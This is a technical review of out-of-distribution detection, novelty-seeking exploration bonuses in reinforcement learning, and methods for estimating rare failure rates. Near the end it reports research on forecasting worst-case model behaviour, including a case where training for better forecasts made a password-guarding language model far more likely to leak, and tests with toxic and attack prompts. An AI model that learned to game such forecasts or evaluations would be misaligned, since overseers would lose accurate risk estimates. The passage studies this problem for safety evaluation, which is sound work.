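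The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it gives a random foreign input a more suspicious score than a random familiar one, which is 50 percent for guessing. Kim and Yoon (2026) note in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* that AUROC can drop below 10 percent when a flow trained on CIFAR-10 has to detect house numbers. Reversing the detector's scores would fix this case but break the opposite case, because a model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density.

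The model trained on CIFAR-10 never produced house numbers when sampled, even though it assigned them high density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed checking whether inputs belong to the typical set. Their test averages the surprise over a group of images and compares it with the average for the training data. Repeated samples from held-out familiar images determine how large the difference must be for the group to count as foreign.

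With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of pairs of house-number images and all groups of ten, but only about 1 percent of familiar groups. Groups help because averaging reduces random variation. In the 100-measurement example, surprise varies by 7 nats for a single sample but only 1.4 nats for the average of 25. A robot looking at one jukebox has no group to average over.

The test also fails when unfamiliar images have the same average surprise as familiar ones. For a flow trained on celebrity faces, the average surprise of CIFAR-10 photographs was so close to that of the familiar images that no threshold could separate them. The same problem occurred with letters and clothing under a PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, where the test flagged only 1 percent of groups of 25 images.

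Typicality doesn't help much with rare objects either. If a model's probabilities exactly matched how often each object appears in household episodes, the average surprise would be 1.5 nats and the snuffer's would be 8.3. The snuffer would look atypical, as a jukebox would. A group of ten snuffers would look even more atypical, although each has a nonzero probability of appearing.

### Later explanations

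*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* describes an early explanation, in which the foreign data sit "inside" the training data, with the same average but less variation. That 2019 paper traces the idea to the first studies of the effect. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) similarly observes that the effect is most likely when the foreign data are simpler than the training data. Kim and Yoon use a decomposition by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem to show why. If $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ the foreign one and $p_\theta$ the model, then

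$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D(Q\Vert p_\theta) - D(P\Vert p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

The left side is the average log density of familiar inputs minus that of foreign inputs. $D$ measures the mismatch between a distribution and the model. A large mismatch between the foreign data and the model makes detection easier, but low entropy in the foreign data makes it harder.

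Suppose $P$ is the 100-measurement distribution, the model matches it perfectly, and the foreign measurements have half the standard deviation. The mismatch favours the familiar inputs by 31.8 nats, but the difference in entropy favours the foreign inputs by 69.3. Even a perfect model therefore gives the foreign inputs an average log density 37.5 nats higher than the familiar ones.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, offer a different explanation. Many models assume that their internal codes follow a single bell curve, while real data may form several clusters. Using a mixture of bell curves lowered the densities of foreign images for both pairs of collections they tested. This mismatch may explain part of the effect, but it can't be the whole cause if a perfect model has the same problem.

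The higher the density a model assigns to an image, the better it can compress that image. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reproduced the effect with PixelCNN and pointed out that a model could compress a different dataset better than the one it was trained on. Simple images are easy to compress, whether or not they are familiar.

Kim and Yoon turned the entropy explanation into a method. They first added random noise to the house-number images, and detection became nearly perfect once the noise was strong enough. In practice, a detector can't be told in advance which images need noise, so theirs compares each input with stored training images and adds more noise to inputs with no close match. The flow then scores the noisy image as usual. This restored the expected order across ten pairs of collections.

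A version that discarded the original image and gave the flow only the noise worked about as well. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, rather than what the picture shows, determines the order of the densities. The result also means that all the information about whether the input is familiar comes from the comparison with stored images.

Recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows usually match or beat fully trained ones when a detector scores them layer by layer. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that the main remedies reduce everything a model has learned about an input to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the responses from many parts of the model but, like the typicality test, it tests groups of inputs.

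### Why classifiers reject rare objects

Many detectors use a classifier, which gives each known class a probability. The simplest detector rejects an input if the highest probability, called the *maximum softmax probability*, is too low.

Suppose the robot's classifier is shown a snuffer and gives "snuffer" 40 percent and "candlestick" 35 percent, because it was trained on too few snuffers to distinguish them from candlesticks. When shown a jukebox, it gives "radio" 40 percent and "cabinet" 30 percent, because it has no correct label. A detector that rejects inputs whose highest score is below 50 percent would reject both, and if the threshold were lowered to 35 percent, it would accept both.

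*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem has no easy fix. A classifier's uncertainty score measures how unsure it is about which known label is right, not whether any known label applies. The classifier can therefore be unsure about an ambiguous picture of something familiar and confident about a picture of something it has no label for.

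Detectors that compare a network's internal features have a related weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used a distance-based detector to look for dogs. Its AUROC was 53.7 percent, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it represented them in much the same way.

Further tests used networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Even a linear classifier trained on features from both familiar and foreign images could not fully separate the harder foreign collections from the familiar images, which suggests that the features had lost some of the necessary information. Keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the useful ones differed between foreign collections, so nobody could choose them in advance.

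### Detection with a long tail

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, measured how much skewed training data harm detection. They compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR10-LT, a version whose most common class has 100 times as many images as its rarest. They trained six detectors on each and tested them on six other image datasets.

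The AUROC of the simplest detector fell from 86 percent with balanced data to 72 percent with skewed data. *Outlier exposure* also trains the network on images from outside the known classes, teaching it to give every class the same probability for those images. Its AUROC fell from 97 to 90 percent. With its threshold set to catch 95 percent of foreign images, it rejected 15 percent of familiar images after balanced training and 35 percent after skewed training.

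The skewed version also contains fewer images overall, so imbalance may not explain the entire drop. But the confusion arose where the network's features for foreign images overlapped heavily with those for rare classes such as horses and ships. Common classes such as airplanes remained well separated.

PASCL, the paper's own method, groups images from the same rare class together in the network's feature space and pushes them away from the extra outlier images. It leaves out the common classes because they are already distinct and would dominate training. Compared with outlier exposure alone, PASCL reduced wrong rejections from 34.8 to 33.4 percent and raised classification accuracy from 73 to 77 percent. Simply giving rare classes more weight had made both results worse.

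Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, also address the opposite mistake, in which a network mistakes an outlier for a member of a common class. Their method, RSCL, adds an output for outliers, groups images from the same rare class together and pushes outliers away from common classes. The strength of the grouping and pushing depends on class size and increases during training.

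RSCL also selects which extra images to learn from. It sorts them into those that resemble common classes, those that resemble rare classes and those that resemble neither. The network trains on a mixture for the first three quarters of training, then only on the images that resemble neither.

The table gives the percentage of familiar images that each detector rejected when set to catch 95 percent of foreign ones. CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT are skewed collections with 100 and 1,000 classes.

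| Method | Needs extra outlier images? | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 75 | 83 | 90 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 33 | 69 | 87 |
| PASCL | Yes | 33 | 68 | 87 |
| RSCL | Yes | 28 | 63 | 73 |

RSCL made the fewest wrong rejections, but it still rejected most of the familiar images in the two larger collections. Its error rate also depended on which foreign images it had to detect. After training on CIFAR10-LT, it rejected 8 percent of familiar images when the foreign images were house numbers, but 52 percent when they were photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble the training images more closely.

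On CIFAR10-LT, most of the improvement over the simplest method came with the extra outlier images. For that dataset and CIFAR100-LT, Feng and colleagues used 300,000 random images, separate from the test collections. Training on such images, known as outlier exposure, gives the network examples of unfamiliar things, but those examples can't represent everything it might encounter. Li and colleagues argue that outlier exposure therefore leaves the basic problem unsolved.

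*Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from comparing images with one another. The method starts with a network pretrained on a separate image collection, adjusts it to the new data and links each image to others with similar features. A second network then combines information from the linked images. The method also uses extra outlier images.

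It reached an AUROC of 97 percent on CIFAR10-LT and 85 percent on CIFAR100-LT, compared with 94 and 79 percent for the best competing methods. Accuracy on the rarer half of the classes rose from 78 to 89 percent on CIFAR10-LT and from 38 to 51 percent on CIFAR100-LT. The false positive rate in this paper is the share of foreign images accepted when the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar ones, so those rates do not belong in the table above.

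On CIFAR10-LT, linking images lowered AUROC from 90 to 84 percent without pretraining, but raised it from 91 to 96 percent with pretraining. Adjusting the pretrained network to the new data added another point. Pretraining probably also showed the network more examples of the rare classes, because a large image collection can contain many ships and trucks even if the labelled training set has few.

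### Looking for a stored match

The stored examples that help agents learn rare cases could in principle also help them tell a rare object, such as a snuffer, from a new one, such as a jukebox. One stored snuffer is enough to provide a match, and the jukebox has none. Kim and Yoon's detector uses this idea by measuring similarity to the closest stored image instead of averaging over the whole collection.

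If a detector measures the distance to the fiftieth-closest example, however, 25 stored snuffers are too few to make another snuffer look familiar. Stored examples also don't solve the problem unless the network represents two snuffers as more alike than a snuffer and a candlestick. In Udayangani and colleagues' tests on CIFAR10-LT, a nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 90 percent, while the maximum softmax probability from the same pretrained network had one of 94 percent.

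### What disagreement between networks shows

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. How much they disagree can show whether an uncertain answer comes from a lack of knowledge or from an ambiguous input.

Suppose a curtain hides all of an object except its handle, and the object is a cup half the time and a jug the other half. Well-trained networks should all assign each answer a probability of 50 percent. More photographs of the same scene would not make their predictions more certain, because the curtain hides the information they need. Now suppose half the networks assign a 99 percent probability to an object being a snuffer, and the other half assign 99 percent to it being a candlestick. The average is again 50 percent for each answer, but the networks' individual predictions differ.

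One common measure of disagreement subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of their average:

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and $M$ is the number of networks. The result is zero for the hidden handle and 0.64 nats for the disputed snuffer, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two equal groups.

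A jukebox can produce the same disagreement, since the networks have not learned about it either. Further training in the same room would tend to settle the disagreement about snuffers but not about jukeboxes. However, the robot has to decide what to do with the object now, before any further training.

Agreement does not guarantee that an object is familiar, either. If all the networks have learned to recognise radios by their dials and speaker grilles, they may all confidently call the jukebox a radio. Li and colleagues include ensembles among the remedies that fail to distinguish label uncertainty from novelty. Disagreement can still help decide which examples to collect, and some exploration bonuses use it for that purpose.

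### When false alarms must be few

Rare objects can cause many false alarms without lowering AUROC much. Suppose jukeboxes are new to a robot and appear in one household episode in a thousand, while the ten rarest familiar objects together appear in three. A detector that gives all eleven the same high score and everything else a low score has an AUROC of over 99.8 percent. Yet three out of four of its alarms are false, all for rare familiar objects that the robot should have accepted.

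NovelCraft, a benchmark from Feeney and colleagues, tests whether detectors with high overall scores also raise useful alarms. An agent takes about 60 actions to build a pogo stick in a modified version of Minecraft. The researchers changed this world in 53 ways, 51 of which add a type of object, such as TNT or a jukebox. The other two, fences around trees and a more productive kind of tree, affect how the agent plays. The unmodified world and four of the changes count as normal, five changes serve to tune the detectors, and 44 appear only in the test.

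Most image benchmarks show one large object in the middle of each picture. In NovelCraft, a new object may be partly hidden or near the edge of the view. NovelCraft scored only frames in which the unusual content filled at least 1 percent of the picture, and weighted the results as if a quarter of frames were novel.

Each detector had two threshold settings. One required 80 percent of its alarms to be correct, and the other required it to catch 95 percent of novel frames.

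| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | Novel frames caught when 80% of alarms are correct | Normal frames flagged when it catches 95% of novel ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCC | Distance from each normal class | 74.5 | 2.55 | 91 |
| ODIN | Confidence after slightly altering the image | 70.5 | 0.11 | 100 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the image | 68.9 | 2.72 | 78 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 58.4 | 0.00 | 90 |
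| Deep ensemble | Average confidence of five classifiers | 55.4 | 2.86 | 100 |

ODIN had the second-best AUROC but caught almost no novel frames when most alarms had to be correct. The ensemble had the worst AUROC and caught the most under that rule, but its results were too close to those of NDCC and the autoencoder to rank the three. All three missed more than 97 percent of novel frames. This ensemble used average confidence, so its result doesn't show how well disagreement among its members would work.

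Detection was easier when the researchers scored whole episodes. This test used only changes that affected play, including helpful and hostile characters, and combined the images with a record of the agent's position, possessions and surroundings. The best combined detector reached an AUROC of 85 percent. With 95 percent of its alarms correct, it caught 75 percent of changed episodes, after an average delay of about 13 frames.

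That precision depends on how common changes are. The published rates imply that about 85 percent of the test episodes contained a change. The detector also flagged 22 percent of the unchanged episodes. If only one episode in a hundred contained a change, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms for every correct one.

Feeney and colleagues also tested the step after detection, in which a system sorts unlabelled images into known and new categories. They told the system how many new categories to find. It correctly grouped 84 percent of images from known categories, but only 42 percent of those from new ones. It put many new objects in the same group as the standard scenes and merged some rare known objects with more common new ones, even though it had labelled examples of the rare objects.

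## Seeking the new without chasing the improbable

Unlike a detector, which can evaluate only the inputs it receives, a reinforcement learning agent can seek out unfamiliar ones. It often must, because many tasks give no reward until the agent has completed a long series of correct actions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that researchers use to test exploration, the player scores only by finding objects or reaching a room's exit, which an agent acting at random almost never does.

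An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward that the agent adds to the task's own reward when it reaches certain situations. The bonus can depend on how rarely the agent has visited a situation or on how unexpected the situation was. The difference matters because an agent that seeks the unexpected can spend its training watching a television whose images it can't predict.

### Counting visits and measuring surprise

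Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the count bonus as

$$b_{\text{count}}(s') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s')}}$$

where $N(s')$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s'$, including the present visit. A surprise bonus is instead

$$b_{\text{surprise}}(s') = -\log_2 p(s' \mid s,a)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent's model of the world gave to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit. For images, the model usually makes a single prediction and the bonus is its squared error. This amounts to the same thing, apart from scaling and a constant, if the prediction is the centre of a bell curve of fixed width.

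After 100,000 episodes, the household robot has seen about 25 candle snuffers and 62,000 cups. The count bonus is 0.2 for a snuffer, 0.004 for a cup and 1 for the first jukebox. The surprise of a snuffer is still 12 bits, because the chance of seeing one in any episode is still about 1 in 4,000. The surprise of a jukebox depends on how much probability the model assigns to things it has never seen. The count bonus therefore ranks the new object above the rare one, but the surprise bonus may not.

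Surprise works well as a bonus when the agent could learn to predict most of what it currently fails to predict. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that surprise bonuses led to efficient exploration on several hard benchmarks and outperformed other simple bonuses on a wide range of tasks.

### The noisy television

Suppose someone puts a television in the robot's room, and at every step it shows one of 256 images at random. Even a perfect model can only give each image a probability of 1/256, so each one always carries 8 bits of surprise. If everything else in the room has become predictable, the robot earns the most bonus by watching television.

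The count bonus does fade, to about 0.03 once the robot has seen each image 1,000 times. A corner the robot has never visited earns a bonus of 1, over 30 times as much, so the robot has a reason to leave.

The average surprise has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 p_{\text{model}}] = H(p_{\text{true}}) + D(p_{\text{true}} \Vert p_{\text{model}})$$

Average surprise is the sum of the world's entropy and the mismatch between the model and the world. If the robot at first considers 65,536 images equally likely, the television gives it 16 bits of surprise per step, 8 from entropy and 8 from mismatch. Learning which 256 images occur removes the mismatch but not the entropy. The 2017 paper treats the mismatch as the ideal bonus and surprise as an approximation that is easier to compute. Its other approximation, *learning progress*, rewards improvement in the model's predictions, so the reward stops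 once the robot has nothing more to learn from the television.

*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) had already rejected the information-theoretic notion of surprise for this reason, arguing that only data with regularities still to be discovered are truly surprising. Barto and colleagues discuss a related measure, *Bayesian surprise*, the change an observation makes to the observer's beliefs. Suppose the robot is unsure whether a door is locked or jammed, then sees a snuffer. A snuffer is equally improbable in both cases, so the robot gets 12 bits of ordinary surprise and no Bayesian surprise about the door. Such measures are harder to use because, according to Aubret and colleagues, information gain is difficult to estimate efficiently, and a common substitute, disagreement among several models, requires training all of them.

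### When no image repeats

The count bonus faded because the television had only 256 images. With a million images, the robot would need a billion steps to see each one 1,000 times. A screen of 64 black or white dots can show about 18 quintillion patterns, so the robot would almost never see the same one twice. Nearly every image would have a count of 1 and a bonus of 1, and the count bonus would fail much as the surprise bonus did.

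Exact counts are also of little use without a television, since two camera images of the same cup are rarely identical. Agents therefore need a substitute that treats similar images alike. A *pseudo-count* comes from a density model. Let $\rho$ be the model's probability for an image before it trains on that image once more, and $\rho'$ its probability afterwards. The pseudo-count is

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

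If the model records frequencies, the formula gives the exact count. For example, an image that made up 10 of the first 100 has $\rho = 10/100$ and $\rho' = 11/101$, and the formula returns 10. When the density model is a network, training on one picture of a cup also raises the probability of similar pictures, so they share a count. In *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain*, Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust (2019) propose that the primate visual system also generalises information about novelty from one state to another.

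*Random network distillation*, or RND, avoids estimating probabilities. One network, with random weights that never change, turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the bonus. The error tends to be small for images like those the second network has often trained on. The target depends only on the current image, so the second network does not need to predict which image comes next. With 256 images, it can learn the right numbers for each one.

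These substitutes have helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Aubret and colleagues list a score of about 160 for a bonus based on errors in predicting raw pixels, 3,459 for a pseudo-count method and 8,152 for RND. The scores come from different papers, and RND had nearly five times as much training as the pseudo-count method. In shorter runs by other researchers, RND scored only a few hundred points.

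Neither substitute reliably solves the problem of endless noise. The agent needs a description that treats all static as the same. The *intrinsic curiosity module*, or ICM, learns to describe images by predicting which action led from one to the next. Anything the robot's actions don't affect doesn't help with that prediction, so a television in the corner tends to drop out of the description. But if the robot holds the remote control, its action produces the random picture, and the television can attract it again.

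### Improbable but familiar

Barto and colleagues' objection to equating improbability with novelty applies to these bonuses too. Aubret and colleagues illustrate it with a wedding. Someone who has been to one wedding in ten years might put the chance of a wedding on any given day at 1 in 3,650. A wedding would then carry almost 12 bits of surprise, but they would know at once what was going on. The count bonus for a second wedding would still be 0.71, even though Barto and colleagues would call it familiar because memory contains a match.

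They accept that treating improbable events as novel may be a good method for machine learning. If a robot needs 25 encounters to learn about snuffers, a bonus that vanished as soon as its memory held a match would stop too early. Their criticism is stronger as a claim about what novelty and surprise are for. In their account, novelty prompts the formation of new representations, while surprise improves predictions.

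A familiar event can also be surprising. In some brain experiments, people hear a series of identical tones interrupted by a cow's moo. Researchers describe the response as a reaction to novelty, although the listeners have all heard a cow before. Animals learn to press a bar that switches a light off about as readily as one that switches it on, even though switching it off presents no new stimulus.

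*Novelty is not surprise* tested the two separately in people. Twelve participants moved between ten images, choosing one of four actions at each, until they found a goal image. An image was novel if a participant had seldom seen it, and surprising if it was improbable given the previous image and action. Choosing at random would have taken about 10,000 actions, but participants found the goal after an average of 118. A model that sought novelty explained their exploration better than one that sought surprise, but surprise helped to explain how quickly they adapted after the researchers secretly swapped two images.

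The layout favoured novelty-seeking, since people kept falling into a few "trap" images and the least familiar images lay closest to the goal. Even so, the results suggest using novelty to decide where to go and surprise to decide how much to learn on arrival. Prioritised replay already uses prediction errors to control learning, by choosing which experiences to learn from again.

### Remembering surprises

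In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) rewarded only surprises that were unfamiliar. An existing method such as RND first makes a prediction, and a *surprise memory* then receives the whole pattern of prediction errors, not just the size of the error. The memory has two parts. One stores up to 128 recent patterns from the current episode and retrieves similar ones. The other is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, which retains patterns across episodes. The bonus is the error in reconstructing the current pattern, so a large but familiar prediction error brings only a small bonus.

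In one version of the noisy television test, the agent searched a maze for a red box and could look at a fresh image of random noise at any time. RND with surprise memory achieved an average return of 0.90, about 25 percent more than RND alone. An agent with no bonus achieved 0.85, so most of the memory's gain came from undoing the harm that the bonus had caused. With or without the memory, the agent received its highest bonus for looking at the television.

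Le and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder learns to copy random noise to its output. If it copied everything, the bonus for real discoveries would disappear too, but in the maze the bonus for the red box was higher with the memory than without it.

Surprise memory brought larger gains in three grid puzzles. The table shows average returns after training, multiplied by 100, first without the memory and then with it.

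| Source of the bonus | Find the key and door | Avoid moving obstacles | Cross the lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | −27 | 78 |
| RND | 48 → 79 | −14 → 71 | 25 → 71 |
| ICM | 6 → 5 | −28 → 44 | 56 → 85 |
| Autoencoder | 1 → 91 | −5 → 68 | 29 → 71 |

In the lava task, every curiosity bonus without the memory made the agent perform worse, because dangerous states were hard to predict and the bonuses drew the agent toward them. With the memory, only ICM beat the agent that had no bonus. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the memory raised RND's score from 2,475 to 5,187 after 50 million frames. All these results are averages over five runs.

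### Choosing goals within reach

A bonus also changes as the agent explores, so the policy has to keep adapting to a moving target. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, instead use a goal-conditioned policy and let the agent choose its own goals. The score of a goal $g$ from state $s$ is

$$\text{SUN}(g \mid s) = \frac{V(s,g)}{n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of visits to the goal and $V(s,g)$ is the discounted value of reaching it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a corner ten steps away that the robot has visited 100 times scores 0.009. A shelf 100 steps away that it has visited twice scores 0.18. A place it saw once, behind a door that it cannot open, scores zero. At this discount, a goal with half as many visits is worth an extra 69 steps of travel.

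To save computation, the agent records how many stored states lie within a fixed distance of each one and updates these counts whenever it adds a state. It keeps pursuing a goal unless the estimated value falls below what it was when the agent chose the goal, since such a drop suggests that something has gone wrong.

Yang and colleagues compared SUN with two methods that choose goals using disagreement among several value networks. The tests included mazes, simulated robots and grids with traps, with 20 runs in each. The table gives averages over all of training, leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the runs. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

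| Method | Share of the goal space visited | Evenness of visits |
|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| AdaGoal | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| DISCOVER | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Random actions | 0.40 | 0.71 |

In two grids with unreachable areas, an agent that used both reachability and counts chose impossible goals about one-eighth as often as one that used counts alone. Counts alone were enough in a task where the agent could reach every goal. The comparison with AdaGoal is slightly unfair to the original idea, because the version for large problems omits the original's explicit limit on how long a goal should take to reach.

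SUN chooses goals only from states the agent has already seen. In this report's terms, it therefore seeks rare states, and it finds unseen states along the way or just beyond them.

In principle, the reachability term should also help with a noisy television. If an image will never appear again, the agent cannot return to it, so its exact value as a goal is zero. But the agent has to learn these values, and none of the main tests included a screen of random images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that counts become uninformative when observations are images, because nearly every state is unique.

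### Does exploring help when the task changes?

Wide exploration can supply data for goals that nobody has set yet, so it should help when the task changes. Balloch, Riedl and colleagues tested this with eleven exploration algorithms in *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024). The agents learned a task, then kept learning after the researchers changed the environment without warning. In one grid world, a different key began to open the door, and in others, lava became safe or harmful. In another test, a simulated walker's thighs doubled in length.

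Exploration affected how quickly agents adapted, but the fastest explorers on the first task were not generally the best at adapting. Two of the most consistent algorithms were RE3, which rewards visits to varied states, and NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights. In the grids, algorithms that learned the first task quickly tended to adapt slowly, while with the walker, algorithms that learned the first task well also tended to adapt well. When lava became safe, some agents never discovered the shortcut across it.

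ICM often learned the first task quickly and then adapted slowly in the grids. Balloch and colleagues attribute this to the feature that protects it from a noisy television. ICM tracks changes that the agent's own actions cause, but the agent doesn't cause a new rule about which key opens the door. Filtering out irrelevant noise in this way can also filter out the change that the agent needs to notice.

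These comparisons mostly include only runs that had mastered the first task, and the algorithms differ in several ways, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of any one kind of bonus. The SUN experiments measured how widely agents explored worlds whose rules stayed the same, so they do not show whether SUN's broader coverage would speed up adaptation.

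## Testing for each difficulty

A researcher can test how an agent handles something new by changing which key opens a door and watching what the agent does next. One such trial provides almost no information about a failure that happens once in a million attempts. For rare events, an engineer has to estimate how often the agent will fail in normal use. Novel events have no such rate, so they have to be tested differently.

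### How many trials a rate requires

Suppose the household robot drops a glass in a fraction $p$ of its lifts. The chance that it completes $n$ lifts without a drop is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5 percent when $p$ is $3/n$. An engineer who has seen no drops in $n$ lifts can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the engineer needs about three million lifts without a drop, or about 4.7 million lifts if the robot drops a single glass during the test.

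The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble normal use, and that the robot stays the same throughout. After a software update, the engineer may therefore have to start counting again.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, those would occur over 8.8 billion miles, and safer cars would have to drive even farther.

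Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo had data from 170 million fully autonomous miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Even with no deaths, that distance would only show a death rate below about 1.8 per 100 million miles. It is far more informative about injuries, since human drivers would cause about 130 reported injuries over the same distance. Waymo claims to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians.

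### Making rare conditions common

An engineer can reduce the number of trials with *importance sampling*, the approach Frank and colleagues took to rare link failures: create the dangerous condition on purpose, then correct for it with density-ratio weights. Suppose the kitchen floor is wet in one episode out of 10,000. The robot falls in a tenth of those episodes and never falls on a dry floor, so its true failure rate is one in 100,000. The engineer wets the floor in half of the test episodes, which gives the weights

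$$w_{\text{wet}} = \frac{0.0001}{0.5} = 0.0002, \qquad w_{\text{dry}} = \frac{0.9999}{0.5} \approx 2$$

In 1,000 test episodes, about 500 have a wet floor and the robot falls in about 50 of them. Each fall counts as 0.0002, so the estimated rate is $50 \times 0.0002 / 1{,}000$, or one fall in 100,000 episodes. This estimate is typically off by about 14 percent. Ordinary testing would take about 5.3 million episodes to be as precise.

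The method only works this well if the engineer knows what makes the robot fall. Suppose a loose cable also makes it fall on dry floors, once in 100,000 episodes, doubling the true rate. The 500 dry episodes will almost certainly contain no such fall, so the estimate will be half of what it should be, and nothing in the results will reveal the mistake. If a dry fall does occur, its weight of 2 will make the estimate about a hundred times too high.

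Chan and colleagues instead tested only the rarest 20 percent of cases. Their test measures how badly an agent handles rare cases, but without weights it does not estimate how often the agent would fail overall.

*Splitting* is useful when nobody knows the cause of a failure but a simulator can measure how close the robot is to one. Suppose the robot spills a drink once in a million trips. A spill starts with the cup slipping, which happens in one trip out of 100. One slip in 100 leads to a steep tilt, and one steep tilt in 100 leads to a spill. The engineer simulates 10,000 trips and saves the state of the simulator at each of the roughly 100 slips. Another 10,000 runs start from those saved slips and produce about 100 steep tilts, and a final 10,000 runs start from the tilts. Multiplying the three fractions gives the spill rate:

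$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Ideally, these 30,000 short runs are as informative as 34 million complete trips. In practice they are less informative, because many of them start from the same few slips. Splitting also helps little with a failure that gives no warning, such as a motor that suddenly stops.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

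Importance sampling and splitting both produce many failures, which may be dangerous outside a simulator. The alternative is to extrapolate from near misses. Jones and colleagues proposed a way to do this for language models in 2025, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) extended it to reinforcement learning.

The method gives every test input a *risk score*, which measures how close the system came to failing. Let $S(\tau)$ be the fraction of inputs with a score above $\tau$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this fraction often follows a straight line:

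$$\log S(\tau) \approx a\tau + b$$

Suppose one input in 10 scores above 2, one in 100 above 4 and one in 1,000 above 6. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2 to the score, so if this trend continues, one input in a million will score above 12. If the system fails at a score of 10, we would expect one failure in 100,000 inputs, even though the test contained no failures.

This forecast is reliable only if the tail stays straight far beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst scores in actual use. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on real prompts marked as toxic, with scores based on the chance that a reply would open with an offensive word. They found that the forecast was too optimistic for all eleven. No forecasting method can fix this if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

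Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model or agent itself to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for actual use. They use the small set to forecast the worst scores in the large one, then adjust the network to reduce the forecast error.

A system could also make the forecast accurate by becoming more dangerous. In one version of the experiment, a language model had instructions never to reveal a password. Training improved the forecast but raised the highest chance of a leak on new inputs from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The main method prevents this by ignoring any adjustment that would raise a score.

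In the reinforcement learning experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. Most grids had no traps, but about 0.15 percent had many. A test set of 96 grids usually contained none of these, while a set of 1,920 contained about three. The risk score was the agent's regret, meaning the reward it lost by not acting optimally. Training with the special objective reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and cut the worst regret by more than two thirds. Ordinary training for more reward reduced the forecast error by a factor of 15, so the special objective had no advantage on that measure. After the researchers added a simple correction to both forecasts, the reduction was a factor of 52 with the special objective and 26 with ordinary training.

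The advantage was clearer in the password experiment, where the special training reduced the error by a factor of about 60, while direct training against leaks reduced it by a factor of less than 6. These tests used small models and mostly artificial inputs. The special training also requires scores on a set large enough to include rare cases, which a forecast is supposed to make unnecessary. It would be most useful to someone who has such a set once and then has to make many forecasts from small sets.

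The method can handle a difference between testing and actual use if it has samples of both. When the test prompts came only from the mildest type of attack and the later prompts from other types, the original squared error rose from about 3 to 14. Training on the same kind of split, which required examples of the other attacks, still reduced the error by a factor of about 59. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures and still have very different worst cases if the system receives enough inputs.

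### Letting other cars cause trouble

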